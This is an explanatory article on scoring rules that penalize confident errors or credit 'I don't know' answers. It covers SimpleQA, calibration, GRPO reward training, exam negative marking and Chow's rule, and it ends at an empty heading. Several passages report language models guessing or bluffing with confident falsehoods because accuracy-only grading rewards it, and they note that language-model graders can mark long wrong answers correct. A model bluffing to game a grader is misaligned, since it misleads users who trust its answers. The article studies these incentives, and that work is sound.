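# Scoring schemes that penalize confident errors and give credit for abstaining

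## The three possible outcomes and the terms used to score them

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes give false answers. One proposed remedy is to deduct points for a wrong answer, or give some credit for "I don't know", so that admitting ignorance no longer scores the same as making a mistake. Examiners have long used such rules on people. Researchers now apply them to language models, both in benchmarks, the standard sets of questions used to compare finished models, and in the training that shapes a model's behaviour.

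In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short questions, each with a single undisputed answer. They illustrate the marking with a question about which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. A model may correctly answer "Wout Weghorst", wrongly answer "Virgil van Dijk", or say that it doesn't know.

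Accuracy, the usual headline measure, is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. On this question, "Wout Weghorst" earns one point, and the other two replies earn nothing. They get the same score even though someone who believed the van Dijk answer would be misled, while someone who got "I don't know" would go and look it up.

### Where the lines between the outcomes run

SimpleQA uses a language model to compare each reply with a reference answer and grade it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A reply is correct if it contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. Any contradiction makes the reply incorrect, even if it is hedged. For example, when the reference answer is Wout Weghorst, "Wout Weghorst and I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure" is incorrect. A reply that neither gives the reference answer nor contradicts it is "not attempted",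 whether it says "I don't know" or suggests searching the internet. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies by hand and disagreed with the grader on two.

Whether a reply counts as an error or an abstention can also depend on the grading instructions. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) uses updated instructions, under which a hedged reply that offers several candidates without committing to one counts as not attempted. A reply that names both Weghorst and van Dijk could therefore be an error under the earlier instructions and an abstention under the updated ones. Plain accuracy gives it zero either way, but a scheme that deducts points for errors would score it differently under the two sets of instructions.

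An abstention is a response that declines to answer. A hallucination here means a plausible falsehood stated as fact, which is close to the definition in OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). For example, in the research paper behind that post, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong.

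Other writers use "hallucination" more broadly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) also counts output that is unsupported or that departs from the material in the prompt, so a summary that adds a true fact missing from the original document would qualify. The narrow sense suits short factual questions, where someone can check the answer against a reference. On such tests, researchers commonly report the share of wrong answers as the hallucination rate, which includes some wrong answers that were hedged.

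### The measures, on two invented models

Suppose two models take the same 20-question test. Model A answers every question and gets 10 right and 10 wrong. Model B gives the same answers except on eight questions, where it says "I don't know". Model A guessed on those eight and got one right and seven wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 | 9 |
| Wrong | 10 | 3 |
| Abstained | 0 | 8 |
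| Accuracy (correct ÷ all questions) | 50% | 45% |
| Error rate (wrong ÷ all questions) | 50% | 15% |
| Coverage (answered ÷ all questions) | 100% | 60% |
| Selective accuracy (correct ÷ answered) | 50% | 75% |

Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers instead of declining. Selective accuracy, which SimpleQA calls "correct given attempted", is the share of answered questions that it gets right. Their product is ordinary accuracy (for model B, 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45), so a model can raise one while lowering the other with little change in accuracy. Model B, for example, gave up one lucky guess and avoided seven errors, but it ranks second by accuracy. If one point were subtracted for each wrong answer, model B would win by 6 to 0.

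Real models show the same pattern. OpenAI compared two of its own on SimpleQA. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. So o4-mini is slightly ahead on accuracy, but its selective accuracy is about 24%, compared with 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of the argument, also reports results on the benchmark. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions, answered 16.0% correctly and got 20.8% wrong, while o4-mini declined 2.6%, answered 20.6% correctly and got 76.8% wrong. The models rank in the same order, but the newer model's abstention rate is 11 points higher than in OpenAI's table, so it would be unwise to read much into small differences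 in coverage between reports.

Selective accuracy means little without coverage. A model that answers one of twenty questions correctly and declines the rest has a selective accuracy of 100% but is close to useless. Frequent abstention doesn't guarantee reliable answers either. In the 2024 SimpleQA results, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, declined 75.3% of the questions and still got nearly four out of five of the rest wrong.

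### Calibration

To decline the right questions, a model needs a usable signal of q, the probability that its best answer to a given question is correct. Calibration is the agreement between the confidence a model states or implies and how often it is correct. The standard comparison is a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days forecast to have a 70% chance of rain. If model A stated 90% confidence in each of its 20 answers, it would be overconfident by 40 percentage points, since half of them are wrong. If model B stated 75% confidence in each of its 12 answers, it would be well calibrated on them, since 9 are right.

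Researchers commonly measure this either by asking the model for a percentage along with its answer, or by asking the same question many times and counting how often the most frequent answer comes back. Wei and colleagues did both, repeating each question 100 times for the second method. The models' stated confidence rose with their accuracy but was consistently too high. Repetition gave a better signal for at least one model, OpenAI's o1-preview, where the frequency of an answer roughly matched its chance of being correct. A model's behaviour can therefore contain information about q even when its stated percentages are too high.

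A well-calibrated model can still have a high error rate. Kalai and colleagues point out in the *Nature* paper that a model that answered every question wrongly, with 0% confidence each time, would have no calibration error but would, by their count, hallucinate on every question. Calibration helps prevent errors only if something makes the model act on its confidence, for example by withholding an answer when q is low.

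### How training changes what a model says

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. The text isn't labelled true or false, so the model learns which continuations are likely. This works well for spelling, which follows regular patterns, but badly for arbitrary facts such as a stranger's birthday. Post-training turns the model into an assistant, often with the added aim of reducing false statements. Developers may fine-tune the model on example answers, use reinforcement learning, or do both. Post-training can improve the model's behaviour but can also damage its calibration. The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

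Reinforcement learning on questions with known answers goes roughly like this:

1. The model generates several responses to the same question. They differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
2. A grader compares each response with the reference answer. For a mathematics problem with a numerical result, a simple program can do it. Factual questions often need a second language model, because "Weghorst" and a full sentence about Weghorst's goals should both pass.
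3. The grader's verdict becomes a number, the reward.
4. An update changes the model's internal parameters slightly, in the direction that makes highly rewarded responses more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely. This is a gradient step.

Then the cycle starts again with new questions. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, sampling 16 responses to each of 32 questions per step. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the response followed the required format. Over the run, accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Rewarding correctness evidently works well, but this reward gives a wrong answer the same score as an honest "I don't know" in the same format.

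The update needs a standard for what counts as a high reward. An older algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), usually trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which uses less compute. Most of the work on abstention rewards discussed here uses some form of GRPO. Its standard is the average reward of the responses to the same question. Responses with above-average rewards have a positive advantage and become more likely with training, while those with below-average rewards have a negative advantage and become less likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the advantage depends entirely on how a response compares with others to the same prompt.

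If every response in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the comparison gives no training signal. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) works through the smallest case, a group of two in which one response abstains and the other is wrong. Under a binary reward, which gives +1 to a correct answer and −1 to everything else, the two responses tie, so training doesn't favor the abstention. If a correct response is added to the group, the abstention and the error get the same negative advantage, and training discourages both. A three-way reward breaks the tie by giving correct answers, abstentions and errors separate values.

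A three-way reward can only act on responses that appear in the sample, so its effect depends on how often the starting model abstains as well as on the reward values. If a model declines a given question once in a hundred tries, a group of 16 responses will contain no abstention about 85% of the time, and in those groups there is no "I don't know" for the reward to reinforce.

GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* describes it, includes a term that penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the version that training started from. This term is called a KL anchor, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) explains that the penalty in its usual form becomes very large where the new model gives a high probability to something the old one almost never did. If a model almost never abstained before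 training, the penalty would probably discourage it from learning to abstain often. The strength of this effect depends on the weight that developers give the term and on whether the reference model stays fixed. In training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty applied only to changes since the last replacement.

### Negative marking in exams

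Penalizing wrong answers comes from exams for people, where it is called negative marking. In JEE Main, an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, a correct answer earned four marks in 2026, a blank earned none, and a wrong answer lost one, according to NDTV. Careers360's *JEE Main 2027 Marking Scheme Explained by NTA* (2026) lists the same gain and deduction for the next round. GATE, an Indian exam for engineering graduates, deducts a third of a mark for a wrong answer to a one-mark multiple-choice question, two thirds for a two-mark one, and nothing for errors on its other question types, according to Gnan's *GATE 2026 Marking Scheme Explained* (2025). Kalai and colleagues also list the AMC contests of the Mathematical Association of America, which discourage guessing too, and the American SAT and GRE in earlier years. The instructions state the rule, so candidates can work out how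 sure they need to be before an answer is worth the risk.

A rational test-taker who knows q and wants the highest expected score can calculate how large a penalty must be before a doubtful answer is no longer worth giving. For a model in training, the penalty is a number attached to some of its sampled responses. The training algorithm compares it with the other scores in a group and uses the result to take thousands of small gradient steps, while the anchor pulls the other way. Experiments are needed to find out whether those steps produce a model that answers and abstains in the same cases as the rational test-taker.

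## How the size of the penalty sets the abstention threshold

Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. If a model's best answer has probability q of being correct, answering brings 1 point with probability q and costs λ points with probability 1 − q. The expected score for answering is

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ.

Abstaining always scores 0, so answering is the better choice when this expression is positive, which happens when q is above

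t = λ/(1 + λ).

An examiner who wants an abstention threshold of t can set the penalty for a wrong answer to λ = t/(1 − t). A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, 75% needs 3, 90% needs 9, and 99% needs 99. Without a penalty, the threshold is 0, and any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues' 2025 preprint gives the same formula, but its list of suggested values pairs a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2. The formula gives 3, which the *Nature* version uses. A test using the preprint's pair would be slightly inconsistent, because a penalty of 2 puts the threshold at about 0.67. A model that followed the instruction to answer only above 75% confidence would then abstain on some questions where answering would raise its expected score. At q = 0.7, for instance, answering would earn 0.1 points on average.

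### Penalizing errors and crediting abstention

Another way to separate errors from abstentions is to give points for abstaining. If an abstention earns a credit a, somewhere between 0 and 1, answering has to beat a instead of 0. That happens when q − λ(1 − q) > a, so the threshold becomes

t = (a + λ)/(1 + λ).

This reduces to the earlier formula when there is no credit for abstaining, and to t = a when there is no penalty for errors. A test that gives 0.75 points for abstaining and 0 points for an error therefore rewards answering only above 75% confidence. Combining a credit of 0.25 with a penalty of 0.5 gives a threshold of 0.5, the same as a penalty of 1 with no credit.

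Giving credit for abstaining and penalizing errors are the same rule on different scales. Subtracting the same number from all three scores, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change which choice has the higher expected score. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0.75 and an error 0. Subtracting 0.75 gives 0.25, 0 and −0.75, and multiplying by 4 gives 1, 0 and −3. In general, subtracting a and dividing by 1 − a converts any abstention credit a below 1 and error penalty λ into an error penalty of (a + λ)/(1 − a) with no credit for abstaining.

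This affects the totals of the two invented models from the 20-question test. With a penalty of 3, model A (10 right, 10 wrong) scores −20 and model B (9 right, 3 wrong, 8 abstentions) scores 0. With a credit of 0.75 and no penalty, A scores 10 and B scores 15. Model B scores higher under both schemes, but its lead is four times as large with the penalty.

Kalai and colleagues call the two versions strategically equivalent and mostly use the credit version because they find its incentives simpler to understand. But the equivalence holds for only one threshold at a time. On a question with a threshold of 0.9, scores run from 0 to 1 in the credit version and from −9 to 1 in the penalty version. If a test mixes thresholds and sums the points, the penalty version gives high-threshold questions much more weight, and two models could swap ranks. People may also respond differently to the two versions.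 *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests* examines how the framing of a scoring rule affects the tendency to guess, using a theory in which people judge losses differently from gains.

### Five questions at four penalties

In this example, a model's best answers to five questions have probabilities of 0.95, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 of being correct. The table shows the expected score for answering each question. The best policy is to answer where the entry is positive and abstain where it is negative.

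| Penalty λ | Threshold t | q = 0.95 | q = 0.8 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.4 | q = 0.1 | Total, best policy | Total, answering all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.8 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −1.4 | −2.6 | 1.0 | −3.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −5.0 | −8.0 | 0.5 | −16.5 |

The best policy answers all five questions at λ = 0, three at λ = 1, two at λ = 3 and one at λ = 9. The threshold applies to each answer separately, so it isn't the model's expected accuracy. At λ = 3 the model would give any answer with more than a 75% chance of being right, but the two it gives have an average chance of 87.5%.

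All this assumes that the model's estimate of q is accurate. Suppose instead that it gives an answer a 90% chance of being correct when the true figure is 70%. At λ = 3, its estimate implies an average gain of 0.6 points per answer, but it loses an average of 0.2. At λ = 1, the same error doesn't affect the score, because 70% and 90% are both above the threshold and the model should answer either way. Underconfidence can also lower the score, since a model that estimates 70% when the true figure is 90% will abstain at λ = 3 and forgo an average of 0.6 points each time.

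When the believed probability and the true probability q fall on opposite sides of t, the expected loss is (1 + λ) times the distance between q and t. The same distance therefore produces a larger loss when the penalty is larger. This matters for the models Wei and colleagues tested on SimpleQA, which consistently overstated their confidence.

### Chow's rule and selective classification

The threshold long predates language models. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters. Worn print or noise in the device can make a character ambiguous. Chow assigned a loss to the consequences of each decision in advance and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. The paper also considered how to make as few errors as possible for a given rejection rate, which is the share of characters the machine declines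 to identify. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rejection rule and how the error and rejection rates depend on each other.

In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) call λ/(1 + λ) "Chow's threshold" and show that some training methods can move a model's learned threshold away from it.

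Chow's rule is optimal when the estimated probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule may not be optimal when those estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data, with supporting results on remote-sensing images. By the same reasoning, a language model that was overconfident about dates but not about place names would do better with a higher confidence threshold for dates.

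El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) treat the subject more generally in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. One part of their selective classifier assigns a category to each item, and the other decides whether to accept that result or reject the item. They focus on the trade-off between the classifier's coverage and its risk, which is the average loss on the items it accepts. With a loss of 1 for each error, risk is 1 minus selective accuracy. On the five questions above, a model that answers everything has an expected error rate of 43%. The rate falls to about 22% if it answers only the three questions it is most confident about, 12.5% with two questions, and 5% with one.

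A user could pick a point on this curve directly by setting a target error rate instead of a penalty. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls this the bounded-improvement model, in which the aim is to answer as many questions as possible while keeping the error rate among the answers below the target. A target of 12.5% would select the two surest questions, as would any penalty between 1.5 and 4.

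However, the two approaches can lead to different decisions on other tests. Suppose a model is certain to get nine of ten questions right and has a 50% chance of getting the tenth right with its best answer. Answering all ten gives an expected error rate of 5%, so a 5% target permits answering the tenth. A penalty of 3 makes answering it worse than abstaining, no matter how easy the other nine are. If a user will act on each answer separately, I expect the penalty to fit better, since the nine correct answers don't help someone misled by the tenth.

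El-Yaniv and Wiener also ask whether a classifier can guarantee zero errors and still accept a useful share of the items, since it could trivially avoid errors by rejecting everything. They prove that it can if there are finitely many candidate rules and one of them is perfect. With infinitely many candidates, this guarantee does not hold in general, and for some data distributions the classifier would have to reject everything.

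### Formula scoring and how people respond to it

Exam penalties are usually meant only to remove the expected gain from blind guessing. On a multiple-choice question with k options, someone who knows nothing has a 1/k chance of guessing right. Formula scoring, the traditional correction, deducts λ = 1/(k − 1) points for each wrong answer. This sets the threshold at 1/k, so a blind guess scores zero on average.

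Frary (1988), in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives the example of an examinee who guesses blindly on 40 four-option questions. The expected result is 10 right and 30 wrong, for a score of 10 − 30/3 = 0. But an examinee who can rule out one option on each of 15 such questions, and guesses among the other three, should get 5 right and 10 wrong, for a gain of 5 − 10/3 = 1⅔ points.

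GATE deducts a third of a mark, which matches this formula for four options. JEE Main deducts only a quarter of what a correct answer earns, which puts the threshold at 20%. A blind guess on a four-option question then gains a quarter of a mark on average, so the penalty is too small to discourage even pure guessing.

These penalties are far smaller than the ones proposed for language models because they only have to offset the expected gain from blind guessing. That gain is very small when a question doesn't list possible answers. For a birthday, with 365 possible dates, a deduction of 1/364 would make a blind guess worth zero on average, but an answer with a 99% chance of being wrong would still have a positive expected score.

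Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, pointed out that formula scoring instructions typically discourage guessing, even though a rational test-taker who wants the highest expected score never does better by leaving a blank. A blind guess leaves the expected score unchanged, and any partial knowledge makes guessing raise it. Real test-takers may misjudge their own uncertainty or have other goals. For example, a candidate who needs one more mark to pass might sensibly guess even when guessing loses points on average. Budescu and Bar-Hillel argue that it is very hard to write adequate instructions for such people. They recommend counting only correct answers, which discourages blanks and depends less on people's motives and judgment.

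Evidence suggests that some examinees leave too many blanks. Frary reports surveys in which examinees wrongly believed that random guessing would lower their scores. In other studies, people who went back to questions they had skipped got more of them right than chance would predict. Studies disagree about how common this is, but timid examinees can score lower than bold ones who know just as much. Timidity can also help when an examinee mistakenly rules out the correct option. Guessing among the remaining options, as the instructions advise, then loses points, while leaving a blank loses nothing.

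Lord (1974) defended formula scoring in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*. He rejected the idea that people either know an answer or guess at random, but outlined another assumption under which formula scoring is clearly superior. According to *A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring*, he assumed that examinees skip only the questions on which they would otherwise guess completely at random. The better-than-chance results on skipped questions suggest that at least some examinees don't behave this way. Frary reads the research as showing that the benefits and harms of formula scoring are both usually minimal.

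Alexis Direr looked for the exam marking system that best estimates a candidate's ability. According to the Paris School of Economics' summary of this research, the most efficient mark for an omitted answer is above zero on tests with few questions.

Only part of the case against formula scoring applies to language models. Budescu and Bar-Hillel's argument that blanks never help assumes a penalty that makes blind guessing break even. But at λ = 3, a model with q = 0.6 gains by abstaining. The problem of misjudged uncertainty still applies, since a low score under a large penalty could result from limited knowledge or from poor estimates of the model's own uncertainty.

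### Who should choose the penalty

The right penalty depends on what the three outcomes are worth to the person who will use the answer. If B is how much better a correct answer is than an abstention, and C is how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention, the penalty λ should be C/B. For example, if a wrong answer wastes an hour of someone's time and a correct one saves five minutes of looking the fact up, the penalty should be 12, which sets the threshold at about 92%. If the fact is so obscure that a correct answer saves an hour, the penalty drops to 1 and the threshold to 50%, even though a wrong answer still wastes an hour.

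The consequences of abstaining vary by application, as do the consequences of an error. *Learning with Rejection* gives the examples of ordering more medical tests and passing a caller on to a customer representative, either of which is often more acceptable than an error. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about errors, contrasting an invented meaning for an acronym with a false claim about how much weight an elevator can carry. They note that OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, only ranks the outcomes: a correct answer is better than no answer, which is better than a wrong one. Any three scores in that order can be rescaled to 1 for a correct answer, 0 for no answer and some negative number for a wrong one, so the ranking is compatible with every threshold between 0 and 1.

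In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues argue that matching benchmark penalties to real harms is impractical, because the harms vary with the problem, the application and the users. They propose stating the threshold in each question, and accept that the chosen values may be somewhat arbitrary or even random. If the threshold is hidden, no single model will be best in general unless it is always correct, because a model should abstain more often when the penalty is higher.

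That makes the test fair, but someone still has to decide how cautious a model should be in ordinary use. The user is often best placed to judge how serious an error would be, but Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely specify a confidence threshold in their prompts. A developer who trains a model with one fixed penalty aims for the same threshold whether the user is settling an argument about football or checking an elevator's load limit.

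## The argument that accuracy grading rewards guessing

Developers have methods that reduce hallucinations, yet their models still state falsehoods with confidence. Kalai and colleagues explain this in four steps. A pretrained model makes errors on arbitrary facts, even if its training text contains none. Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but on a test that counts only correct answers, guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Most influential benchmarks are scored this way. Developers optimize their models for those benchmarks, so the models keep guessing.

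The claims about pretraining and guessing are mathematical, and anyone can check the claim about benchmarks by reading the benchmarks' grading rules. The claim about developers is causal, so it needs evidence about what leads models to behave as they do.

### Errors that pretraining leaves behind

A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, and neither would one that only recited error-free text. A proof that pretrained models make errors therefore has to use some property that pretraining gives them. Kalai and colleagues use a weak form of calibration. They compare writing text with sorting finished texts into valid ones and errors, a task they call the "Is-It-Valid" problem. Half of the texts are valid ones from the source of the training data, and half are errors picked at random.

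Any language model can do this sorting, because it assigns a probability to every text. Let |E| be the number of possible errors and |V| the number of valid texts. The model labels a text valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise labels it an error. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of real text and the share of the model's own output that lies above the cutoff. Pretraining should make δ small, because if it were large, scaling the probabilities of all the texts above the cutoff by the same factor would improve the model's predictions, and training would tend to make that change.

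The factor of 2 comes from the way the sorting task weights errors. If the model labels an error valid, it generates that error with probability above 1/|E|. In the sorting task, the same error has a weight of only 1/(2|E|), because errors together make up half of the test. If the model also often mistakes valid text for errors, much of the real text lies below the 1/|E| cutoff, and a calibrated model puts about as much of its own output there. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, so the rest must be errors.

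Ignoring abstentions, if a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, the model gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Since 364 dates are wrong, the cutoff is 1/364. Every date's probability is below the cutoff, so the model labels them all errors. It misclassifies only the true date, which makes its sorting error rate 50%. By the formula, at least 1 − 1/364 of the birthdays it writes will be wrong, or about 99.7%. The actual figure is 364/365, which is also about 99.7%. With something as regular as spelling, the sorting error rate is close to zero, so the formula allows almost error-free writing.

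Applying this to a whole body of training text requires an estimate of how often a question will concern a fact that the text never mentions. Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing, which takes the share of observations seen exactly once as an estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, about 20% of birthday questions from the same source should concern people whose birthdays are missing from the training data, so a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The model could memorize the facts that appear once, but they matter because they indicate how many facts are missing altogether.

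The full bound subtracts corrections that are large for small datasets. With a million training examples and perfect calibration, a 20% share of facts seen once guarantees an error rate of at least about 8%. With a billion, that minimum rises to about 19%. Kalai and colleagues say that a later empirical study by Miao and Kearns largely supports the relationship.

Missing facts don't explain every hallucination. Models often invent references to books and articles, even though few real references should appear only once in training text, since they usually recur on web pages and in CVs. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. Their 2025 preprint has a clearer example of a model unsuited to its task. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the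 word and found one. Training text also contains falsehoods, although the theorem assumes it doesn't. Duke University Libraries' *It's 2026. Why Are LLMs Still Hallucinating?* (2026) notes that a model may repeat the claim that the moon landing was a hoax if the claim appears often enough.

OpenAI's post lists the inevitability of hallucinations as a misconception, because a model can abstain. Storchan (2026), in *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations*, instead takes OpenAI to be saying that hallucinations are inherent in the statistical design of language models. The preprint describes a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated in the theorem's sense. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out removing the errors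 in post-training, though the model would lose that calibration.

### Why a guess beats an abstention

Kalai and colleagues' Observation 1 concerns binary graders, which score every response 0 or 1, with 0 for all abstentions and 1 for at least one other response. The test-taker knows these rules but may not know which response is correct. Whatever the test-taker believes about that, abstaining never has the highest expected score.

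A question has finitely many plausible responses, and at least one of them is correct. The probabilities that the test-taker assigns to each being correct must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one response has a probability above zero. If the question asks for a birthday, for example, some date must have at least a 1-in-365 chance. Giving that response has a positive expected score, while abstaining scores zero.

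This is the case where the penalty and threshold are both zero, and it requires no assumption about how good the model's estimate of q is. It does assume that "I don't know" is never the correct answer, which is false for some tests. Kalai and colleagues mention BBQ, a test of social bias that asks, for example, whether a Christian or a Muslim seen fleeing an explosion was more likely to have planted the bomb. The answer key lists "I don't know" as correct for many of its questions.

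According to the preprint, accuracy grading still rewards guessing when a model can search the web but the search fails to produce a confident answer. Better models will have fewer questions to guess at, but OpenAI expects some questions to remain unanswerable regardless of a model's size or its ability to search and reason.

OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison shows that a large number of guesses can add little accuracy. The older o4-mini, which rarely declined to answer, led the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini by only 2 percentage points on correct answers and had an error rate 49 percentage points higher. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a penalty of about 0.04 points per error would make the two models tie, and any larger penalty would put the newer model ahead.

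GPT-5-mini's accuracy was lower than the older model's because it declined questions, mostly ones that it would have got wrong, and not because it knew less. In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues also ran both models with an instruction to make their best guess. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, while its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on only about 9% of the questions it had previously declined, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer.

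### How ten benchmarks grade an abstention

Kalai and colleagues examined four leaderboards to find out how common binary grading is. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine existing benchmarks, while the other two are the leaderboards for SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Together the four leaderboards use ten benchmarks, and the preprint lists how each benchmark scores "I don't know".

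| Benchmark | What it tests | How it is scored | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level questions | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions from many subjects | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| IFEval | Following writing instructions | Program checks each instruction | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Match with a reference answer | None |
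| WildBench | Replies to real user chats | Ten-point rubric | Partial |
| BBH | 23 varied tasks | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | Match with a reference answer | None |
| MuSR | Multistep reasoning | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| SWE-bench | Software problems from GitHub | Code passes tests | None |
| HLE | Expert questions from dozens of fields | Multiple choice or match with a reference answer | None |

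WildBench is the only one of the ten benchmarks that gives any credit for abstaining, and even there an abstention may score below an error. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Four of the ten benchmarks use language models as graders, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such graders can mark long, incorrect solutions as correct, even in mathematics. These grading errors make bluffing score better than the proof assumes.

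The survey by Kalai and colleagues is small and draws on leaderboards they viewed in June 2025. Their choice of benchmarks was reasonable for the time. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, reported results on GPQA, SWE-bench and HLE. Some benchmarks already penalized errors, but they weren't on the four leaderboards surveyed.

The ten benchmarks are not all equally relevant to hallucination. An IFEval task might ask for a summary of at least 300 words without commas, and it is hard to see what an honest abstention would look like. Binary grading is a more serious problem for GPQA or HLE, where a model may not know the answer and a guess can earn a point. Even SimpleQA can reward guesses, because others often report plain accuracy as its headline result, as Kalai and colleagues note.

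### Do benchmark scores shape the models?

Kalai and colleagues write that developers effectively optimize benchmark scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. OpenAI is more cautious in its post, writing that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Evaluations could still contribute if a developer compares several versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest accuracy, or uses the same kind of grading as a reward in training.

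The evidence for the selection route is mostly indirect. Kalai and colleagues tried a simple consistency check on four leading models, and it reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. That establishes an incentive, but we don't know how often developers have acted on it. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* raises the suspicion that developers optimized two Chinese reasoning models, Kimi-K2-Thinking and GLM-4.7-Thinking, for benchmark scores. The models usually do well on other tests but did badly on HalluHard, which measures hallucinations in realistic conversations. However, a model can be better at mathematics than at legal citations for many other reasons. As a counterexample, OpenAI released a model that scored below its predecessor on SimpleQA accuracy because it abstained more, so accuracy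 on that test clearly wasn't all that mattered to the company.

There is better evidence that training with a binary reward can reduce abstention. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They instructed the model in every problem to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. A correct answer earned 1, and a wrong answer or an abstention earned 0.

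They then tested the models on three sets of questions with no valid answer: word problems, competition problems that another model had altered to make them unsolvable, and factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?". Refusals fell for every model on every set. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. After training, eleven of the twelve combinations of model and test set had refusal rates below 10%.

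Shi and colleagues also repeated the training with unsolvable versions of 10% of the problems, on which only "I don't know" earned the point. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems and 99% of the unanswerable factual questions. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 90% to 85%. The smallest model barely changed at 10% and learned to refuse only when 30% of the problems were unsolvable.

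The loss of refusals fits Kalai and colleagues' argument, because the original reward never gave a model a reason to refuse. But every problem in the original training set also had an answer, so the models could have learned to expect one. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of scoring errors and abstentions equally. The remedy is limited too, because it still gave no reward for "I don't know" on a solvable problem that was too hard for the model. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge, but their tests measured refusals on questions that nobody could answer. Those tests show whether a model recognizes that a problem lacks a necessary number, which is different from recognizing that it has forgotten a date. The TruthRL experiments test the effect of the reward more directly by comparing a binary reward with a three-way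 one.

### Reasoning models and rival explanations

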